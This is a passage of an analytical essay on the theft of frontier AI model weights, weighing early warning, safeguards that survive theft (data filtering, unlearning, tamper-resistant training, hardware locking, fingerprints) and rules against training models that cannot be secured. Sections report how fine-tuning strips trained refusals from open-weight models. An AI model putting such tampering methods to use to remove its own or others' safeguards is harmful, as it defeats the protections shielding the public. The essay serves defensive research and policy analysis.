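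Neither company has published its methods or said exactly when it made the discoveries. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic could publish those attacks without putting any system in use at risk.

Withholding the methods makes little sense against a state that has already copied the models, since it could use those models to look for the same weaknesses. But it does keep the methods from criminals and from states whose spies have not yet succeeded. The companies also tightened security around their most capable models, which is consistent with preparing for rivals to have the capability. Their stated reason for haste is that laboratories outside America are doing this research too, which would apply even without spying.

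Because the discovery dates are secret, outsiders can't work out how long the buffer was or how much of it had passed before the public heard. The part after the public heard is short, given that two of the world's best-funded technology companies expect to finish protecting their own systems only in the first half of 2027. Smaller organisations may well take longer.

In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new algorithms. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on. For now, the December weaknesses give people a reason to speed up a change they had already planned. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations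 should judge their readiness by how easily they can swap one algorithm for another.

### When repair is slower than discovery

The main objection to this approach is that early warning is of little use to defenders who cannot act on it in time. Open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A patch also protects only the people who install it, as the NHS learned from WannaCry. Some losses cannot be repaired later. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. New algorithms cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded and may one day read.

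Engineered pathogens are a harder case. In an earlier version of its scaling policy, Anthropic said that a model able to help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage. It saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to match. Amodei says a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. Regulators moved much faster for Covid-19 vaccines, but the process still took most of a year while people were dying.

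Defenders of the approach can answer that slow repair is a reason to start earlier. Much of the delay in fixing software comes from relying on overstretched volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to fix their own code and patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. More money and staff for open-source projects would probably speed up their repairs too.

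For pathogens, the best reply is that many defences are useful whichever disease is coming. Toner's examples include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, and screening orders for custom-made DNA. Governments can begin all of these before a dangerous model exists. Toner judged that governments already had enough warning, because companies' own tests suggested that models would soon help novices create known pathogens.

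This answer is convincing for most software but only partly convincing for disease. Masks and monitoring would reduce deaths in an engineered pandemic, but nobody can reverse the release of a pathogen or quickly make everyone immune to it. If a model could give many people the means to cause a pandemic, its developer would need much better security than companies have today, or a good reason to train the model at all.

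### The price of assuming the worst

Treating every capability as lost uses up time that defenders could spend on dangerous bugs, and many of them have little to spare. Cornelißen reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings and ended up with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck says that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

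Exaggerating the chance of theft can also lead a government to buy the wrong protection. Suppose a programme costs $2 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage if a rival stole a particular model, but would otherwise be useless. A government that assumes theft is certain would expect a net benefit of $3 billion. If the real chance is 30%, the programme prevents $1.5 billion of damage on average, which is less than it costs. The exaggeration matters much less for measures that are worthwhile even if no theft occurs. Fixing old software flaws helps against every attacker, and organisations would have had to replace the vulnerable cryptography eventually.

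Keeping a model from legitimate users also has a downside, and it does not stop a state that has already stolen the model from using it. Once defenders have had their head start, the remaining reason to restrict access is to keep the model from criminals and others who have not stolen it. Developers have begun to offer partial access. Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals in October. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

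A developer should not set its own security budget on the assumption that its weights have already been stolen, because that budget affects whether they are stolen. A hospital supplier can sensibly prepare on that assumption, since its preparations don't affect the chance of theft.

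## Building safeguards that still work after theft

Early warning helps defenders prepare for a stolen model. A developer can also build protections into the weights or the chips before a theft, so that a stolen copy is less useful to the thief. The best of these safeguards make it harder to get dangerous knowledge out of a model, but nobody has shown that any safeguard of this kind would stop a state.

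### The case for shifting effort

Once a developer has taken the cheaper security measures, the next ones may cost a great deal and barely lower the chance of theft. The same money might prevent more harm if spent on limiting what a thief can do with the stolen weights.

jbash, a commenter who used to work in formal security, leaned this way on an online forum. Another commenter had argued that a developer whose AI greatly speeds up its own research needs SL5, meaning that a top-priority Chinese operation would probably fail to steal the weights within two years. jbash thought nobody could protect a file in use that well for that long, and that no company would adopt the measures RAND describes. In jbash's experience, organisations that asked for high assurance refused to do what it required, then usually adopted something much weaker and pretended it was equivalent.

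Someone then asked whether it would be better to work on limiting harm after a theft or on persuading companies to adopt far stricter security. jbash tended to prefer limiting harm, because security strict enough to work would basically shut a company down and let a less careful rival take its place. But jbash doubted that companies would try to limit harm either, since they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

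That last doubt now looks too pessimistic. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the most capable state attackers outside the scope of its safeguards, so at least one company has publicly acknowledged the problem. Companies also have reasons besides theft to adopt some of these protections. For example, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can't reveal it to a customer who tries to trick it into answering.

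### Which safeguards go with the copy

Stolen weights don't come with the developer's account bans, usage monitoring or output filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that users can easily switch off filters even when a developer releases them with a model. Trained refusals, gaps in the model's knowledge and hidden identifying marks are in the weights, so they remain in a stolen copy, but the thief can try to undo them. If the weights are encrypted and tied to particular chips, a thief who copies the file still can't read it without that hardware.

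Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter as freely as a thief can alter a stolen model.

Refusals do badly in these tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It gave answers to harmful requests a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. Similarly, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers cut refusals to nearly zero in gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model, while largely preserving its abilities.

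### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. Models gain most of their knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which they process enormous amounts of text. If a developer removes the text on a dangerous subject before pretraining, a thief has to teach the model that subject, which is harder than extracting knowledge it already has.

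O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first searched each training document for terms linked to biological threats, and more than 90% of documents contained too few to need further checking. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then removed those it rated as dangerous from the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second step and removed every flagged document. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. The filtered models did much worse on questions about threat-related biology, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

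To simulate a thief's attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this retraining on about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what models protected only after pretraining could withstand.

The attack is still small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands, but they expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and text on real weapons could be harder to produce.

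AI companies have had weaker results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The team left testing whether the safeguard survives retraining for future work. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the cut, probably because the remaining text was enough to learn from.

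Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at Anthropic, later explained on social media why the company decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He said that narrow filters had relatively small effects, and that broad ones would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. A researcher who had worked on filtering replied that it was hard to judge this without knowing how carefully Anthropic had filtered or how it had measured the results.

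### Finer filters and removable modules

Newer work tries to remove more of the dangerous knowledge while keeping more of the useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, so that a mostly harmless document could stay in the training data without its few dangerous phrases. Because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving related subjects such as biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering whole documents.

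Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on a filtered dataset. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) kept the dangerous material in the training data and gave the model a small extra module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. The virology module learned from every virology paper, while the rest of the model learned from only some. Deleting the module afterwards removed most of what the model had gained from those papers.

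In each of these experiments, the researchers then retrained the model on the missing subject to see how easily the knowledge came back.

| Study | Protection | Model size (parameters) | Retraining budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered documents | 6.9 billion | About 300 million tokens | Withstood over ten times as much as models protected after pretraining |
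| Rathi and Radford | Filtered tokens | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Enough to match an unfiltered model | Largest model needed 13 times as many tokens as one with the knowledge removed after training |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered documents plus suppression | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Enough to match an unfiltered model | Largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone |
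| Roland and colleagues | Removable modules | 50 million to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Resisted about as well as filtered models |

The absolute amounts are small, even though the multiples are large. The 2.09 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment are about 1.6 million words, roughly twice the length of the Bible, and about 0.01% of the text the model trained on. This figure is hard to compare with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens because the teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, which may be easier than relearning enough to answer hard questions.

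Rathi and Radford report that their largest filtered model was as weak on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This ratio overstates the effort a thief would need to restore the knowledge, because the stolen model already understands language and knows plenty of biology, and would only have to learn the missing subject.

Some of the trends are encouraging. Among Roland and colleagues' models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions on the removed subjects widened with model size, and Glarou and Jaggi's largest model took more than five times as much retraining as their smallest. But frontier models are probably hundreds of times larger than any in the table, judging by the size of their weights files, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

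Modules also make segmentation more useful to a developer that expects theft. The developer could run a version without virology in most of its data centres and keep the virology module at one or two heavily guarded sites. Someone who broke into an ordinary data centre would then get a less dangerous model. This helps only if the developer keeps the pieces apart, because a thief who reached the complete version would still get everything.

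Modules also cope better than filtering with imperfect labels, which matters because no filter will catch every dangerous document on the internet. When half the training text had no labels, Roland and colleagues' method removed the sensitive subjects considerably better than filtering did. This may be because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly changes the removable part of the model, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found with a similar method.

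No developer is known to use modules in a frontier model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Roland and colleagues' method as early research that the company has not applied to any Claude model and may never apply.

### Protections added after pretraining

Pretraining a frontier model again is very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called unlearning. In one common method, the developer collects text on the unwanted subject and adjusts the model until that text produces scrambled activity inside it, while trying to keep the model's response to all other text unchanged.

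Unlearned models often do badly on tests of the removed subject, but the knowledge tends to come back quickly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that unlearning has hidden dangerous knowledge without removing it. When Roland and colleagues compared their modules with an unlearning method on an 800-million-parameter model, a small amount of retraining mostly reversed the unlearning. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, even further training on unrelated text quickly made this kind of protection ineffective.

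A protection added after pretraining can still cover one of the gaps left by filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology papers that contained the answers to the test questions, and the models used them successfully. Adding such a protection made the models much worse at this. But none of the defences they tested held up when the models were both retrained and given relevant information.

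Tamper-resistant training is meant to make protections harder to undo. The developer simulates a thief's retraining, records how it changes the weights, and then trains the model to behave safely even after such a change. The best-known early method, TAR, dates from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Hossain and colleagues tested five specially defended versions of one Llama model, including one that used TAR, and all five failed. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because in earlier tests it had struggled to resist retraining and had made models less fluent.

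Other methods from that period fared little better. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often reported that their defences withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers usually broke them within several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make retraining burdensome.

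A newer method, PATCHER, simulates much longer attacks and saves computing power by reusing each simulation many times. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports its main results on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and includes tests on models with up to 8 billion. After one attack, the protected model complied with 18% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. After an attack with different data, the figures were 71% and 76%. A thief can try several attacks and keep the best result, so the second pair of figures better indicates how well the method would work against theft.

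### Weights that run only on approved chips

A developer can also encrypt the weights and let only approved chips decrypt them. When a server starts the model, its chip uses a secret built into the hardware to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software. The chip then receives the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory. Someone who copies the encrypted file from a disk can't use it without the key.

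Casper and colleagues think this approach, which they call hardware locking, would be useful only in niche applications because it needs specialised, secure hardware that many people don't have. But they are considering models that a developer shares with outsiders. A company protecting its own servers has an easier job because it chooses the chips.

Hardware locking fails if the thief gets the key or finds a readable copy of the weights. Researchers may need readable weights while developing a model, and a state might tamper with the chips before they reach the data centre. Locking lowers the chance that a thief gets a usable model, but it does not limit what the model can do once the thief has decrypted it.

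Another technique, homomorphic encryption, would let a computer run a model without ever decrypting it. Casper and colleagues report that current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which makes them far too limited for frontier models. Keeping a small part of an ordinary model on a separate server doesn't help much either, because attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts.

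### Fingerprints that identify a stolen copy

A fingerprint can help show where a stolen model came from, though it doesn't stop anyone from using the model. A developer might train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the weights. Investigators can then check a suspicious model for the response or, if they have its weights, for the pattern. Even without a deliberate mark, they can use statistical tests to judge whether two models were trained independently.

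A mark on a model could reveal a theft that the developer had missed. Casper and colleagues note that some marks can identify a single copy of a model. A developer that marked the copy in each data centre differently could work out which copy had leaked.

Fingerprinting works best if the thief sells or releases the model. If an intelligence service runs a stolen model on its own closed network, investigators may never have anything to examine. A thief who suspects a fingerprint can also try to remove it, and researchers still struggle to make fingerprints that are both hard to notice and hard to erase.

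### States and general skills

These safeguards work mainly by requiring more time, money and expertise from a thief, and a state has plenty of all three. Under RAND's definition, an OC5 operation can have a budget of up to $1 billion, and a $200,000 dataset would be 0.02% of that maximum. A state with its own weapons laboratories may already have the experts and documents needed to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge.

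Wallace and colleagues came closer than most researchers to testing what a capable thief could do with a model. They assumed an attacker with AI expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Retraining substantially improved gpt-oss's results on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer, but it still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on most of them. That result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but a thief who stole a frontier model would start with a far stronger one.

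Filtering may still be worthwhile after a state steals a model, because the state may have its copy stolen or pass it to an ally. If the state hasn't restored the missing knowledge, the later users would have to restore it themselves, probably with less money and expertise.

Filtering also suits some dangers much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns that from a small share of its training documents. Programming skill comes from a vast amount of useful material. A model that can find and fix bugs has most of what it needs to find bugs to exploit, and no filter can pick out code that teaches only the second skill. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity papers in their experiment, but they measured how well the model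 predicted those papers, not whether it could break into anything. They warn that some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly.

General research skill is even harder to remove, since it is much of what developers are trying to build. It can also make up for missing facts if the model can search the internet. Casper and colleagues expect a model that knows a subject to search for information on it better than one that doesn't, as human experts do, but they know of no direct test on large models.

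The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is still uncertain how well such safeguards would work against real attacks. There is more reason to doubt than to believe that they would work against a state that has stolen a frontier model.

### One budget spent two ways

Suppose a developer has $200 million to spend and faces a 70% chance that a state will steal its weights. A theft would cause $3 billion of harm through weapons knowledge that filtering could target and $7 billion through general skills such as hacking and research. If the developer spends none of the money, the expected harm is 70% of the $10 billion total, or $7 billion.

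The developer could spend its whole budget on security, which would lower the chance of theft to 50%. Or it could spend it all on filtering and similar safeguards, which would prevent $1.8 billion of the $3 billion in harm if a theft occurred. It could also spend half on each. The first half of each programme would probably achieve more than the second, so suppose that half the budget lowers the chance of theft to 57% when spent on security and prevents $1.4 billion of the harm when spent on safeguards.

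| Use of the budget | Chance of theft | Harm if theft occurs | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 70% | $10.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| All on security | 50% | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| All on safeguards | 70% | $8.2 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Half on each | 57% | $8.6 billion | $4.9 billion |

These numbers are invented to illustrate what the choice depends on. Security does better than safeguards here mainly because it reduces every kind of harm, while filtering reduces only one. If jbash is right and spending the whole budget on security would lower the chance of theft only to 60%, security would leave $6 billion of expected harm, making safeguards the better choice. If the state can easily restore the missing knowledge, safeguards lose most of their benefit. If weapons knowledge accounted for $8 billion of the harm and filtering prevented the same 60% of it,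 safeguards would cut expected harm to about $3.6 billion, well below the expected harm with security.

The table leaves out some drawbacks and benefits. Filtering can make a model less useful to honest scientists, but it also protects against misuse by customers. Security protects the developer's lead but can slow its staff.

A developer can improve its security after training a model, but filtering the training data at that point means paying to train the model again. The developer therefore has to decide whether to filter the data before it knows how dangerous the model will be.

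## Not training models that cannot be secured

A developer that can neither prevent the theft of its weights nor make a stolen copy much less useful can still choose not to train the model. People have proposed two rules for when to do this. One is not to train a model until security is good enough to protect it. The other is not to build anything the developer could not tolerate a rival having.

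The two rules have the same result until security improves. Suppose a company decides that SL4 is enough security for a model that could design new pathogens. It puts off training one because it is only at SL3, then spends two years reaching SL4. The rule about security now allows the training. The rule about rivals still forbids it, as long as the company assumes that a state will get the weights anyway and would not want that state to have the model.

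AI companies have written the rule about security into their policies, with a growing number of exceptions. The rule about rivals barely appears in those policies. Its clearest precedent is the 1969 US decision to give up biological weapons.

### The decision rule

To apply either rule, a developer has to compare the benefit of building a model with the expected harm from its theft. Let *B* be the benefit, *p* the chance of theft, as before, and *A* the harm that theft would add. The developer should build the model only if *B* is greater than *p* × *A*.

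The added harm from theft, *A*, is usually much smaller than all the harm the rival could do with the model, because the rival would probably have got a similar model eventually. If theft gives the rival the model *g* months sooner than any other route would, and the rival does *h* of harm in each month it has the model, then *A* is *g* × *h*.

In an invented example, the model is worth $20 billion and *h* is $2 billion a month. The table gives the expected added harm for three rivals.

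| How far behind the rival is | Added harm if theft occurs | Expected, 20% chance of theft | Expected, 70% chance | Expected, theft certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $6 billion |
| 12 months | $24 billion | $4.8 billion | $16.8 billion | $24 billion |
| 3 years | $72 billion | $14.4 billion | $50.4 billion | $72 billion |

The developer should build the model wherever the expected harm is below $20 billion. If the rival is three months behind, the expected harm is below that even when theft is certain. If the rival is three years behind, the developer should build only if it can make theft unlikely. At a 70% chance of theft, building is no longer justified once the rival is a little over 14 months behind.

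A developer that follows the rule about security waits until it can move from the 70% column to the 20% column. A developer that follows the rule about rivals assumes theft and uses only the last column, so waiting for better security doesn't help.

Under this strategy, a developer with a huge lead holds back, while one in a close race goes ahead. The leader would give away far more if its weights were stolen, and it can wait because nobody is about to overtake it.

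Theft may also reduce the benefit, since some of it may come from being ahead, such as a military advantage or customers whom competitors can't yet serve. If half of the $20 billion depends on the lead and the chance of theft is 70%, the expected benefit is $10 billion plus 30% of the other $10 billion, or $13 billion. The developer should then not build the model if the rival is a year behind, although it should if the whole benefit would survive theft.

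A monthly rate of harm also describes some dangers poorly. Someone who releases a pathogen may do nearly all the damage at once. In that case, *A* is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the increase in its probability caused by theft. If theft made a $1 trillion pandemic five percentage points more likely, *A* would be $50 billion, and a 70% chance of theft would make the expected harm $35 billion. Even a rival three months behind could add that much harm if defenders needed those three months to finish a vaccine.

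Nobody can measure *h* for a model that doesn't exist yet. Companies have instead listed dangerous abilities and specified the security each one requires.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known version of the rule against training models that cannot be secured is in the first edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. Anthropic (2023) distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing it, which include theft. Because of the risks of possession, it set conditions for training models as well as releasing them. The company promised to pause training if a model was about to become too capable for its security measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

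Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure of scale that counts both computing power and better training methods, rose fourfold. The company aimed to have the tests trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that no model could pass that point between two tests. If one did, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. The tests were meant to measure a model's underlying knowledge and abilities rather than whether it refused requests.

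Anthropic said in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, the company said it might loosen the rules after consulting governments.

Even this version did not require Anthropic to stop a determined state. Before training the most dangerous class of model it had yet defined, the company had to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal the weights, and impossible for states to do so "without significant expense". A state mounting one of RAND's OC5 operations might well accept that expense. For a later class of model, Anthropic sketched stricter security that would make theft prohibitively expensive for a state, even with the help of many employees. It guessed that this would take new research and several years of planning.

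By May 2025 the policy had more exceptions. Anthropic still promised to pause pretraining if a model needed stronger security than the company had, and to delete weights it could not protect even with temporary measures. But it excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, reasoning that models at that level would add little to what such states could already do. This judgement about added harm is reasonable if the tests support it. Anthropic also said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

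The February 2026 rewrite went further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and turned some safeguards, including RAND's SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company did not lower any existing protections. The table compares the first version with those of May 2025 and July 2026.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
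|---|---|---|---|
| If security falls short | Pause training; lock down and perhaps delete the weights | Pause pretraining; use temporary measures; delete the weights as a last resort | No general promise to pause; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security the company requires of itself | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; significant expense for states | Protection against most attackers, but not states that target the company | Existing protections maintained or improved |
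| If rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Requirements may be lowered | The main reason for not promising to pause alone |

In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development if it is clearly the only developer that has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and it cannot yet match them. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also aims to do ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

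Anthropic's industry recommendations partly reflect the rule about rivals. They call for roughly SL4 security for models that can automate AI research, but the exact requirement would depend on the most capable plausible thief that isn't part of a credible safety regime. Developers within such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so Anthropic could tolerate some rivals having the model.

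Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone, although it could always have revised the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is more critical, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he counts the company's promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments it abandoned.

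The criticism of the promise is fair. A developer is most tempted to train a model it cannot secure when competitors are close, which is when the 2026 policy leaves it free to do so. But under the formula, that is also when the developer has the least reason to hold back, at least if its competitors' models are just as easy to steal.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies had hedged their promises before Anthropic rewrote its own. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required strong security controls for models that reached a "High" level of capability in a dangerous field such as biology. It had not yet worked out what security would be enough for the next level, "Critical", and promised to halt further development of any model that reached it until it had. But it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk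 system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended security of about SL4 on RAND's scale for a model that could automate AI research. But the company addressed its recommendations to the whole industry, and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

All three companies therefore accept that some models need better security before anyone should train them, but none promises to wait for that security regardless of what its competitors do.

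### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces part of the announcement, in which he wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection of its weights than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees off work that advances the frontier, and that its current products are unaffected.

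Some coverage confused the pretraining delay with a separate pause on releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) begins by reporting that the company was pausing the release of its latest model. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, but because its filters for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. The release pause does little against theft because those models already exist, whereas delaying pretraining gives the company more time to prepare before the next set of weights exists.

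The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will hardly slow AI progress, mainly because research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and says this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

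Both can be right, since six weeks without a new training run may matter to customers and investors even if the company's research barely slows. But if Lifland is right, almost all of the delay's value comes from what Anthropic does with the time. In the earlier example, a ten-percentage-point cut in the chance of theft would avert $2.4 billion of expected harm if the rival was a year behind, and $0.6 billion if it was three months behind. A delay that sets progress back two or three days would be a small sacrifice for that reduction in harm.

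Six weeks is probably too short to do much against the strongest states. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that stopping them would take years of planning, and outside estimates still put the company at around SL3. Six weeks might be enough to close off some easier routes, such as unnecessary employee access. According to Johnson, Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

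Outsiders can't tell how much of a sacrifice this was. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably speak up if the public statement were a cover for racing ahead. Neither commenter had evidence. A report by independent evaluators on what changed between November and January would help settle the question, especially if it covered the security of the weights.

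### The renunciation of 1969

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist advising the US government on arms control, visited a building where the army made anthrax spores. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he asked his guide why the country made them, and the guide said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because the United States could afford hydrogen bombs and most countries could not. It had nothing to gain from introducing what he calls a "super cheap strategic weapon".

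The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966) reported Meselson's view that if weapons of mass killing had to exist, expensive ones were less undesirable than cheap ones. In April 1969 he told senators that American policy could have an important, possibly decisive, effect on whether other countries took up chemical and biological warfare, so he opposed judging each weapon separately by its military usefulness. He also made his arguments to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become President Nixon's national security adviser.

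Nixon renounced biological weapons that November and limited the American programme to defensive research. Meselson's argument was only one of the reasons. The public also disliked germ warfare, officers doubted the weapons would be reliable in battle, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

This case fits the rule about rivals almost exactly. Meselson was concerned that an American programme would show other governments that such weapons worked and were worth having. He was not asking whether the army could guard its anthrax, since other governments could learn this without stealing anything. American research might have brought a country with no programme of its own decades closer to a usable weapon. In the formula, *g* was enormous and *B* was small.

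Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, note that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. After the United States renounced its own, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992. Meselson later led the scientific team that traced the deaths to the plant.

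Nixon had expected American intelligence to catch this kind of cheating. In his statement, which Dilemma X's *Remembering yesteryear* (2013) reproduces, he assured the public that restraint would not leave the country open to surprise, because its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. Those agencies did not grasp the size of the Soviet effort until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

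The Soviet programme disproves the hope that restraint by one side will bring restraint from the other. It weakens Meselson's argument less, because that argument was mainly about countries that did not yet have the weapon. The Soviet Union was already close to the American level, so it would have learned little from an American programme, and the United States gave up little by ending its own. It is hard to know how many other countries stayed out of the field because of Nixon's decision. A few, including Iraq and South Africa, later started programmes anyway.

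The main weakness of the comparison with AI is that a developer would give up much more than the United States did. The United States hardly needed biological weapons, and it kept a nuclear deterrent in case someone cheated. A company that doesn't train a frontier model gives up a great deal of revenue and the model's uses in medical research and software repair, and it may have nothing comparable to fall back on. The precedent is more useful for a narrow capability than for a whole model. For example, a developer could follow Meselson by refusing to train a model specifically to design pathogens, while building one that is good at most other things.

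### The less careful developer

The most common objection to restraint is that somebody less careful will build the model instead. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that declining to build AI may simply put it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

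RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a careful company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it develops advanced AI quickly and 60% if someone else in the race does. Stopping alone would then lower that chance by 20 percentage points.

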